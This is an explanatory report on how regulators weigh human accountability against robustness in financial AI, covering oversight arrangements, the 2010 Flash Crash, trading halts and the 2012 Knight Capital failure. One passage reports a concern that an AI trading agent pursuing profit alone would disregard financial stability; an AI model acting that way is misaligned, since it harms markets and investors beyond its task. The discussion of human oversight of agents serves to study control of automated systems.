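# Human Accountability and Robustness in Financial AI: How Regulators Weigh Them

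## What accountability and robustness mean, and how they can conflict

Financial firms have used computers to make or prepare decisions since the 1950s. Early programs followed fixed rules written by people, such as an instruction to sell a share once its price fell below a set level. Later, machine learning let programs derive their own rules from past data, and banks now use it to score borrowers, catch fraud and trade. The newest systems, called agentic AI, plan and carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal with little human input.

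Regulators want accountability in financial AI, meaning that someone answers for what a system does. They also want robustness, meaning that the system and the market around it keep working in unusual conditions. The two goals are usually compatible. But a step that makes it easier for someone to answer for a decision can also make a system slower, less accurate or more like other firms' systems, and a regulator then has to give up some accountability or some robustness.

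Financial AI systems vary in how much they decide without a human. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) notes that autonomous programs have long run high-frequency trading, where orders go out in fractions of a second. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, reported little evidence that generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, was being used for fully autonomous trading. Some firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate trading signals and prepare orders.

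### Accountability

Accountability means that a named person or firm must explain an automated decision and that someone can penalise them for it. It involves several burdens, which can fall on different people.

The lightest form of accountability is the duty to explain. When a supervisor, a court or a disappointed customer asks why the system did what it did, somebody has to answer. A head of lending can explain why the bank chose a model, which tests it passed and what limits it runs under, with little idea of how it turned one applicant's data into a refusal. The Financial Stability Board uses "explainability" more narrowly, to mean the extent to which people can understand how a model gets from inputs to outputs, and treats it as a matter of degree. In one of its examples, an insurer's supplier admits that it does not fully understand how its own language model arrives at a given output.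 Nobody can give the narrow kind of explanation in that case, but the insurer can still answer for choosing the model and for having qualified staff check its outputs.

Legal liability determines who pays, which is usually the firm. Aldasoro and colleagues mention a case from outside finance in which Air Canada was liable for false information its chatbot gave a customer. It was up to the airline to determine which employee, if any, had been careless with the chatbot.

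Personal sanctions penalise individual employees. A regulator can fine a manager or ban them from the industry, and an employer can take back a bonus. These sanctions probably change behaviour most, since a company can treat a fine as a cost of business, while a ban stops a manager from working in the industry. They are also the hardest to apply to an automated decision, because one team builds the model, another tests it, a third uses it, and a supplier may change it in between.

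General principles for AI tend not to impose this last burden. As Aldasoro and colleagues summarise them, the *entities* that develop or deploy AI are responsible for its outcomes and must have some way of correcting errors. The Financial Stability Board also includes people, saying that even where machines do most of the monitoring, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability". What a court or regulator can do to those individuals depends on national law.

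### Robustness of a firm and robustness of a market

Firm-level robustness means that one firm's system keeps working within safe limits when data, markets or software behave unexpectedly. This depends partly on the model. The Financial Stability Board defines robustness as how well an AI performs in new conditions. It lists stability separately, which includes whether the AI gives different answers to the same question at different times. A robust firm also limits the damage from problems that have little to do with the model, such as a price feed failing or a programmer installing the wrong version of the software.

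System-level robustness means the market as a whole absorbs shocks even when many automated systems react at once. Robust firms do not necessarily make a robust market.

Suppose ten funds own the same share, which trades at 100. Each fund has a well-tested rule that sells its holding at a set price, so that it never loses more than it can bear. The first fund sells at 95, the second at 93, and so on down to 77. Each sale lowers the price by 2. Bad news then takes the share from 100 to 95. The first fund sells and the price drops to 93, which triggers the second fund's sale, and after ten sales the share stands at 75. The news accounts for 5 points of the fall and the rules for the other 20. Every system did what its owner intended. More testing inside any one fund would not have helped, because the danger came from what the other nine held and the prices at which they would sell.

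Something like this happened in October 1987, when US share prices had their largest one-day percentage fall. Observers largely blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that relied on computer models but on nothing people would now call AI. Aldasoro and colleagues describe how the models placed automatic sell orders once prices fell below a chosen level and how, with many institutions using such models, the first wave of selling set off the next.

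### Supervising firms and supervising the system

Regulators divide their work along the same line. Microprudential supervision examines institutions one at a time, and macroprudential supervision examines the financial system as a whole. A microprudential supervisor who visited the fund that sells at 91 would approve of its rule as sensible, while a macroprudential one would ask how many other funds hold the share and at what prices they sell. Central banks lend to sound banks in a panic and watch for risks that build up across the system, and in many countries they also supervise individual banks. Market regulators oversee brokers, exchanges and asset managers, set rules for how they trade and punish those who break them. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national authorities and international standard-setting bodies, but its decisions are not binding. It focuses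 on the whole system. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) warned of a possible disorderly correction in markets and of the risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The final version of the FSB's AI practices, from 15 October 2026, is also voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

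A bank can check a fraud model against millions of past payments. Macroprudential supervisors, who watch the whole financial system, have a harder job in this respect because they have few past crises to learn from. Crises are rare and each has its own causes, as Aldasoro and colleagues note, so supervisors cannot be sure that the next one will resemble those before it.

### Forms of human oversight

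Both kinds of supervisor put a good deal of faith in human oversight, a phrase that covers quite different arrangements.

- Human in the loop: a person approves each decision before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board suggests this where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim.
- Human on the loop: a person watches an automated system and steps in periodically or when needed. A chatbot that passes frustrated customers to a member of staff works this way.
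- Human in command: people set how much autonomy a system has and its limits, but do not review individual decisions. This suits highly autonomous systems such as AI agents.
- Kill switch: a mechanism that halts or restricts one firm's automated system. It can shut the system down at once or hand its work back to people by stages.

A firm can combine a kill switch with any of the other arrangements. The switch protects the firm that uses it, and its effect on everyone else depends on what the system was doing. If the system was buying in a falling market, shutting it off removes a buyer. A circuit breaker, by contrast, is a rule of a trading venue or market that automatically pauses trading for all firms there when prices move too far.

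### Where the aims conflict

Accountability and robustness can conflict because people need time to check decisions. If a trading desk sends 2,000 orders a minute and a competent person needs 30 seconds to check each one, every minute's orders require 60,000 seconds of checking. One reviewer can supply only 60 seconds a minute, so the desk needs 1,000 reviewers working at once.

In practice the desk needs more reviewers than that, because orders come in bursts and a staff that just matches the average rate can't catch up. If the rate doubles to 4,000 a minute in a falling market, the queue grows by 2,000 orders every minute. Even with enough reviewers, each order leaves half a minute late, and at the normal rate the desk has produced another 1,000 by then. A strategy that depends on current prices cannot work with that delay. The benefit of the review is that a person has looked at every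 order and can answer for it.

Reviewing one order in a hundred cuts the load to 20 orders a minute, or 600 seconds of checking, which ten reviewers can manage. Sending orders out without waiting for the check also removes the delay. People are then on the loop, and they can no longer stop a bad order before it reaches the market. If a software fault spoils every order, the sample will include a bad one within about a hundred orders, or three seconds. The reviewer then needs 30 seconds to examine it, and by then up to 1,100 bad orders have gone out. A rarer fault can go undetected for longer. If it spoils one order in a thousand, the desk sends two bad orders a minute, and a reviewer will see one every 50 minutes on average, after about a hundred have reached the market.

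The desk might instead put someone in command. That person sets limits on order size, price and total exposure. Software checks all 2,000 orders against these limits with almost no delay, and a kill switch stops the desk if it breaches one. But no person judges individual orders, so a foolish order within the limits goes through, and the person in command can explain only why they chose those limits.

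AI agents make it harder for people to check every decision. The Financial Stability Board says that one agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, and it calls real-time human monitoring impractical as firms use more agents. But a firm can sometimes have people review a slower part of the process. One large bank in the Board's case studies processes millions of payments a day, too many for people to approve individually. Its AI agent looks for new fraud patterns and drafts detection rules, and the bank's fraud analysts approve each rule before it takes effect. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, which the bank attributes partly to the agent. This approach works because fraud patterns change more slowly than payments arrive. A trading desk may not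 have a similarly slow step for people to review.

Requiring a model to be explainable may also make it less accurate. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs may predict better than a short formula, but hardly anyone can say why it reached a given answer. The Financial Stability Board, a body of financial authorities, accepts such models for some fraud detection, where better prediction may be worth the loss of explanation, but wants more explanation where a model greatly affects customers, as in lending. It tells firms to consider a more explainable model, "even if performance is inferior", if extra tests and controls cannot bring an opaque model's risk within what the firm will tolerate.

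How often firms face this trade-off is less clear. In another of the case studies, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing non-AI model. The new model did not do so consistently. Stability was one of its weaknesses, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank kept the old model and so sacrificed neither accountability nor robustness. Explainability also helps a firm notice errors and see when a model has become out of date. An opaque model's advantage on past data may therefore overstate its advantage in new conditions, where robustness matters.

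Accountability can also weaken robustness in a less obvious way, by making firms more alike. A manager who must justify a choice of model has good reason to pick one that competitors use and that the supervisor has already seen. If every manager reasons this way, the market ends up with a few models from a few suppliers. Aldasoro and colleagues describe how models that learn from the same large datasets, use similar methods and come from the same providers lead to herding, in which many traders or systems take the same position at the same time. They cite Khandani and Lo, who argued in 2008 that similar models were among the main causes of the 2007 hedge fund crisis. Researchers have since begun to test the effect in simulated markets of AI traders. Common rules can also cause herding if they lead every firm to cut its risk at the same signal. Some authorities have tried to use human oversight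 to prevent this. China's 2018 guidance for financial institutions, for example, required manual intervention to stop algorithms from amplifying market swings.

Fear of blame can lead reviewers to approve a system's recommendations even when they disagree. A reviewer who approves a bad recommendation shares the blame with the people who tested the system, but one who wrongly overrides a recommendation is blamed alone. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, also makes approval more likely. The firm may not object, since it has a signature for every decision. If the trading desk hired 500 reviewers for work that needs 1,000, each would have 15 seconds for a 30-second check, but the firm would still have all its signatures.

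The Financial Stability Board says that overseers need the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and advises firms to investigate cases where people approve an agent's recommendations every time. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of poor oversight, because reviewers should approve most of a good system's recommendations. A firm would have to test whether its reviewers catch mistakes, perhaps by deliberately adding errors to some recommendations.

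### The case that accountability makes systems robust

Many supervisors would instead say that accountability strengthens robustness. A manager who must explain a failure, and could lose a career over it, has good reason to insist on tests, sensible limits and a working kill switch. Systems that nobody is responsible for tend to go unrepaired. The Financial Stability Board warns that without clear accountability inside a firm, "critical issues may be overlooked". This judgement is plausible, though the Board does not measure the effect. It assumes that the manager understands the system well enough to see trouble coming, has the power to stop it, and stands to lose more from a failure than to gain from letting the system run. A trader whose bonus depends on this year's profit may not meet the last condition.

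The argument is also much stronger for firms than for markets. In the example of the ten funds, the threat of a penalty for losing clients' money gives each manager a reason to keep the selling rule, or even to set it a little higher so as to sell before the others. A manager who dropped the rule for the good of the market would have to explain the resulting loss to the fund's own investors. Aldasoro and colleagues worry that an AI agent with profit as its only goal will disregard financial stability. The managers' accountability also leaves stability out, since each can defend the decision to sell and none is responsible for the 20 points that the rules together took off the price. A regulator has to address that combined effect by acting on the market itself, for example with automatic trading halts.

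## The 2010 Flash Crash and automatic trading halts

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in four and a half minutes, with no news to explain it, and recovered most of the loss within about twenty minutes. The main futures contract stopped falling when a Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. The episode became known as the Flash Crash and led US regulators to put automatic limits on the price of almost every listed share.

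The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. Their staffs published joint findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

### The sell order and the five-second pause

Markets were already falling that day. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, which was about $55,000 at the time.

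The company left the sale to an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the whole market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no minimum price or time limit. The sale took about twenty minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, using both traders who entered orders by hand and algorithms that took account of price and time.

High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms rarely hold much for long, so they soon wanted to sell, and often sold to each other. The regulators' staffs found that between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. All of these trades counted toward the volume that determined how much the algorithm tried to sell. Suppose the market trades 30,000 contracts in a minute, so the algorithm tries to sell 2,700 in the next. If high-frequency traders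 then pass contracts among themselves until volume reaches 60,000 in a minute, the algorithm tries to sell 5,400, even though no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), who chaired the exchange's parent company, CME Group, told a Senate committee that just before then the price had dropped 12.75 index points in about half a second, as several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts.

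That drop triggered a safeguard called Stop Logic, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) describes. Many investors leave stop orders, which can trigger one another like the selling rules of the ten funds in the earlier example. If a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points, Stop Logic pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nothing trades until an auction sets a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 and prices steadied. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

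Individual shares had no such pause, and some kept falling after the futures had turned. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture, for example, went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and back to $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, in a different paper also called *The Flash Crash*). The circuit breaker for the whole stock market required a fall of at least 10%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have halted trading.

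### What later research found

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before, although many people blamed these traders for the crash. They used records of every regular E-mini trade on 6 May and those three days, from more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little, they classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and compared their holdings with the price second by second. Together, these 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

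The fast traders probably did not start the crash, but they did little to stop it. Shortly before the pause they sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. A limit on holdings is good risk control for any one firm, but on 6 May every fast trader reached its limit at about the same time, and the market ran short of buyers. The study covers only completed trades, so it cannot show how many buy offers the fast traders withdrew.

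The role of the large sell order is more disputed. A third paper, *The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019), puts more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs buy where prices are low and sell where they are high, which keeps prices in line between Chicago futures and New York shares. An INSEAD Knowledge article on the same research explains that prices in different venues had diverged just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this divergence were the first to crash. Without arbitrageurs, the fund company could sell only to buyers in Chicago, which cost it heavily. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive".

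Kyle and Obizhaeva compare the sale with others that came before market falls, such as the bank Société Générale's sale of a rogue trader's positions in January 2008. They find that prices fell more in 2010 than they would expect from the size of the order, and suggest that the company sold too fast. This fits the official criticism of the algorithm, since the company had sold as much before without a crash.

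The pause may also deserve less credit for the recovery than it usually gets. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini and in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, to the millisecond. They found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late at about the time the crash started, so traders may have mistaken old prices for current ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark the trades as late, and the recovery began right afterward. Perhaps traders had pulled out because they did not trust the data, and came back when they could see the problem. But the marking started shortly after the pause, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Aldrich and colleagues call their idea tentative and accept that the recovery may have needed the pause as well.

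### Who answered for the crash

The regulators' report did not name the fund company, though others soon identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company was not penalised, and neither were the fast traders as a group. Selling futures to protect a portfolio is legal, and no rule required the algorithm to have a minimum price.

Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, was the only person punished in connection with the crash. Police arrested him in April 2015, five years later. Sarao practised spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program usually kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps above the lowest offer, and moved them with the market so that hardly anyone could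 buy from them. On 6 May it changed its orders more than 81,000 times and sold only 81 contracts. At their peak the orders were worth over $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the market.

Sarao agreed to pay about $38.6 million, accepted a permanent trading ban, and pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. He had faced 22 counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years, but the judge gave him a year of home detention in addition to the four months he had already spent in jail. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes the leniency to his help in catching other market cheats. More than a dozen people have since faced spoofing charges, according to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*.

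None of this shows that Sarao caused the crash. He admitted only to adding to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders. His program's orders left the market at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall began. Aldrich and colleagues found that large orders so far from the current price had little or no effect on later prices. They thought it "highly unlikely" that his spoofing caused the crash, and argued that nobody could have foreseen such a result. But they could not rule out that some trading programs tracked those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

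Much about the crash remains uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues point out that researchers cannot see the code of the algorithms that traded that day or rerun the afternoon with one trader removed. If the crash needed an unsettled market, a carelessly designed algorithm, fast traders with small position limits and a faulty data feed, then several people contributed to it, and most of them broke no rule. Sarao was easier to prosecute because spoofing is an offence whether or not it causes a crash.

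Closer human oversight could have helped early on, because the sell algorithm ran for 13 minutes before the pause, long enough for the fund company to notice the falling price and switch it off. A minimum price would have been a simpler remedy. It would have slowed the sale but made the company's decisions easier to defend, so accountability and robustness did not conflict in this case. But nobody could have reviewed orders during the final drop, which took half a second.

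### How the halts work now

The United States now has two kinds of automatic halt for shares. The first covers the whole market and depends on how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts all trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Neither of these halts applies from 3:25 p.m., because the market closes at 4:00. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 6,000 on Monday, the thresholds on Tuesday would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800.

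The second kind covers single shares. In June 2010, regulators introduced a basic version that paused trading in an S&P 500 share after its price moved 10% in five minutes. *SEC Circuit Breaker Doesn't Go Far Enough*, a piece in the trade publication *WatersTechnology*, called the rules a nice try but "still behind the times". One weakness was that the pause began only after a share had traded at a bad price. The SEC approved a replacement, limit up-limit down, as a pilot in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019. It prevents trades outside a band around the recent price.

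The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A computer system averages the share's trades over the past five minutes to get a reference price. It updates this price only when the new average differs by at least 1%.
2. It adds and subtracts a fixed percentage to get the band. A large company's share with a reference price of $25 has a 5% band, from $23.75 to $26.25.
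3. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the highest bid rises to $26.25, a 15-second "limit state" begins.
4. If traders fill or cancel the orders at the limit within 15 seconds, trading carries on. If they do not, the share pauses for five minutes.

The percentage depends on the share's previous closing price and on its tier. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large US firms, along with some heavily traded funds. Tier 2 contains nearly everything else.

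| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day for all of Tier 1 and for Tier 2 shares at or below $3. Accenture traded at a cent during the crash, but a 5% band around $39.98 would have prevented trades below about $37.98.

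In 2025 the bands triggered 97,195 limit states, of which 10,763 led to trading pauses, or about 43 pauses each trading day. In most cases, then, the orders at the limit cleared within 15 seconds. These figures do not show how prices would have moved without the bands.

Futures exchanges still use much shorter pauses. CME Group's *Velocity Logic*, for example, describes one that stops trading in a future and its options for a few seconds while customers adjust their orders.

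### Three later tests

On 24 August 2015, after heavy falls in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped by about 5% within minutes of opening. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but the single-share bands triggered 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. Many of these were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Traders normally price such a fund by adding up the value of its holdings, but they could not do that when some holdings had not opened or were paused. One fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded about a quarter below its previous close, far below the value of the shares it held.

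The bands prevented one-cent trades but made arbitrage harder, and Menkveld and Yueshen blamed a breakdown in arbitrage for the 2010 crash. Each pause was reasonable for the share concerned, but hundreds of pauses at different times left traders without the prices they needed. The exchanges later changed how they set the bands at the start of the day and how they reopen paused shares.

China's market-wide circuit breaker, which took effect on Monday 4 January 2016, did worse. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large mainland companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index passed both thresholds that Monday, the second within minutes of reopening. On Thursday it fell 5% about 12 minutes into trading and reached 7% roughly two minutes after the halt ended. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

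The US version had its first real use in March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic frightened investors. *Wall Street circuit breakers* (Morris, 2020) reported that trading stopped less than five minutes after the opening on 9 March. It was the first market-wide halt since 1997, and a second followed by Thursday of that week, according to Kiplinger's *How Do Stock Market Circuit Breakers Work?*. Two more followed on 16 and 18 March. The index never reached the 13% threshold, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. This is fairly weak evidence that the halts themselves calmed the market, because the group included the exchanges that run them and the Federal Reserve was taking emergency measures in the same weeks.

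### Does a threshold attract selling?

Critics of circuit breakers say a known threshold draws prices towards it, which they call the magnet effect. Suppose the market is down 6% and will halt at 7%. Investors who have to raise cash today may not be able to sell once the halt begins, so they sell now. Possible buyers have less reason to hurry, since prices may be lower after the halt. More sellers and fewer buyers push the decline to 7%, which it might not have reached otherwise.

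*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how the prospect of a trading halt affects the market. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares sell as a halt becomes likely, because they cannot cut their risk while the market is shut. Their selling lowers prices, makes them more volatile near the threshold that triggers a halt, and raises the chance of reaching it.

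China in 2016 is the best-known example of the magnet effect, which its securities regulator mentioned when it dropped its trading-halt rule. The US halt of 27 October 1997 looks similar. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow Jones index had lost 350 points. When it resumed, the index lost another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day.

These cases are suggestive, but prices may fall through any threshold during a panic. Chinese shares lost more than another 10% that January after the rule was removed, so the rule was hardly the main cause of the slump, though it may have sped up the selling on those two days. March 2020 is evidence against a strong magnet effect, because the US market came within about one percentage point of the second threshold without reaching it.

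The most likely explanation for the difference is the design of the halts. In China, only two percentage points separated a short halt from a closure for the rest of the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to rush when the market reopened. The 1997 US thresholds were also close together, at about 4.5% and 7%. The current US thresholds are six or seven points apart, and the first two halt trading for only 15 minutes. These episodes are consistent with the idea that investors rush to avoid a long closure much more than a short one, but there are too few of them to prove it.

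Pauses in single shares happen often enough to be tested better. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) compared pauses on Nasdaq with similar price moves that did not trigger one. Traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses tended to break a run of falling or rising prices and helped the market find a new price, but volatility and trading costs were higher afterwards. A halt can therefore be useful without calming the market, if it gives buyers time to work out what a share is worth.

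### People answer for the rule

An automatic rule halted trading at 2:45:28 on 6 May 2010. People had decided in advance that a six-point move would trigger a halt and that it would last five seconds. This kind of oversight is closest to human in command, applied to a market instead of a firm. Its drawback is that the rule will also halt a justified fall in prices.

People can still answer for the design of automatic halts. Two weeks after the crash, Duffy explained Stop Logic to senators. The operating committee for the US price bands has to report on them every year, and the SEC has to approve any change, which it refused to do for one proposal in 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). In China, the chairman of the securities regulator, Xiao Gang, lost his post in February 2016, six weeks after the circuit breaker failed. The government gave no public reason, however, and the stock market had also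 crashed the summer before.

The latest US rule returns some decisions about halting trading to people. Some exchanges are extending share trading through the night, when there are fewer buyers and sellers. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets price bands of 20% for most shares between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., due to start on 6 December 2026. If a share closed at $50 and last traded at $48 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade overnight between $38.40 and $60. Trading does not pause automatically when the price reaches the edge of the band, but staff at the exchange that lists the share may halt it for the rest of the night if they think the market is no longer orderly. Staff can consider news that a fixed rule would miss, but they will be slower, and a mistaken halt could stop investors from trading for hours.

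## Knight Capital in 2012 and the rules on trading controls

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new software. An old program on that server sent unwanted orders to the market for about 45 minutes before Knight stopped it. Unlike the Flash Crash, which involved many firms, most of which broke no rule, this failure began inside a single firm. Knight had a legal duty to guard against such a failure, and its chief executive had signed a certificate about its controls that March.

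The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives a detailed account of the events at Knight in 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### How an old program came back

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Some of its orders went through a router called SMARS, which split orders from elsewhere in the firm (parent orders) into smaller child orders for the exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares for a customer, SMARS might send five child orders of 200, after which it had to stop sending them.

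Power Peg, an old function of SMARS, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would have kept sending child orders even when the parent order was complete, but this did no harm while it was switched off.

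In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and the new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began copying the code onto its eight servers in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody did. A "yes" flag would therefore start the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

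Knight had a chance to notice the problem before the market opened. Some orders for the early-morning session triggered automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of these emails between 8:01 and 9:30 a.m. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff had no instruction to act on them and generally did not review them. Warnings can fail even when they appear on a trader's own screen, as Citigroup found in 2022.

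### What 45 minutes cost

Power Peg turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information. Knight unintentionally ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others without owning them, and would have to buy them back.

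Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute. If losses grew evenly, stopping after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million, and after five minutes to about $51 million.

Assuming that the loss grew evenly over time probably overstates the early losses. A firm that keeps buying a share drives up its price, so later purchases cost more, and a large holding is harder to sell without pushing the price back down. If doubling a position quadruples the cost of building and unwinding it, and the position grows steadily, the loss grows with the square of the time.

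| Trading stops after | Loss if it grew evenly | Loss if it grew with the square of time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $0.2 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $5.7 million |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | $460 million |

Both columns are rough estimates because the SEC gives only the total loss. Under either assumption, nearly 90% or more of the loss came after the first five minutes.

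The error also gave some investors worse prices than they would have got otherwise, and others better ones. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. The effect on the market as a whole was probably much smaller, because Knight's unwanted purchases and sales were nearly equal in value.

### Why nobody stopped it

Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up as soon as the market opened. They were on the loop, in the sense used earlier, but they had no quick way to find the cause and no rule requiring them to stop trading even if they hadn't found it.

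The positions appeared in an account that Knight used for trades its systems could not match to an order. The account received several kinds of trade, so staff could not quickly tell where these positions came from. The main risk screen, PMON, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone watching it had to remember them. It also lagged and gave inaccurate reports when trading was heavy, as it was that morning.

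That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an automatic block at the limit would have stopped the router in about one second, and Knight would have lost perhaps $170,000 if losses grew evenly.

Knight did have a control on prices, which kept an order within 9.5% of the best price available when SMARS received it. The control didn't cover orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 orders.

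Staff then suspected the new code and made the problem worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still held Power Peg, so further parent orders activated it there too. Removing the newest change is often a sensible response to a software fault, but Knight did it while the system was still connected to the market.

The SEC concluded that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Without it, a technician who disconnected the router would have been making a business decision, and may well have preferred to spend a few more minutes looking for the bug. A firm can avoid this by authorizing someone in advance to stop the system and not requiring that person to justify a false alarm.

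### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) described a hypothetical case in which a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and the firm takes two minutes to notice. By then the algorithm has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

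The Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), has three main parts.

The first is a set of limits that software applies before an order reaches the market. A broker must set thresholds for its own capital and for each customer's credit, and reject orders that would exceed them. If a customer has a limit of $50 million and has already used $49.9 million, the system should refuse an order for $200,000. It should also reject orders that have an implausible price or size or look like duplicates. A broker meets this requirement if its controls were "reasonably designed" to prevent such orders, even if one gets through.

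Second, the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of its financial limits. This ended naked access, in which some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's identity with no checks. A broker may buy the software from an independent supplier, but only the broker may adjust the limits, and it can't rely on tools that the customer built. One respondent to the SEC's consultation objected that the delay from independent checks "could destroy the business model" of some trading arrangements, but the SEC decided that the risks were too great to let customers police themselves. Speed and control do conflict here, though much less than in the example of the 1,000 human reviewers, because software can check an order in a tiny fraction of a second.

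The third part requires the broker to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place. Some firms called this costly and wanted a chief risk officer, a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive or an equivalent officer. It expected the duty to strengthen compliance and to get business and compliance staff talking to each other.

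### Which duties Knight broke

The SEC found that Knight had broken every part of the rule that bore on the accident:

- It had no adequate check on orders as they left SMARS, such as a comparison of what came out with what had gone in.
- It had no firm-wide capital limit that could block orders.
- It had no adequate procedures for installing code, dealing with disused code or responding to incidents.
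- Its written description of its controls was incomplete and partly wrong.
- Its reviews never considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.
- The chief executive's certificate did not certify what the rule required.

Knight also broke short-selling rules because its router sold shares the firm had neither borrowed nor arranged to borrow, and marked the sales incorrectly.

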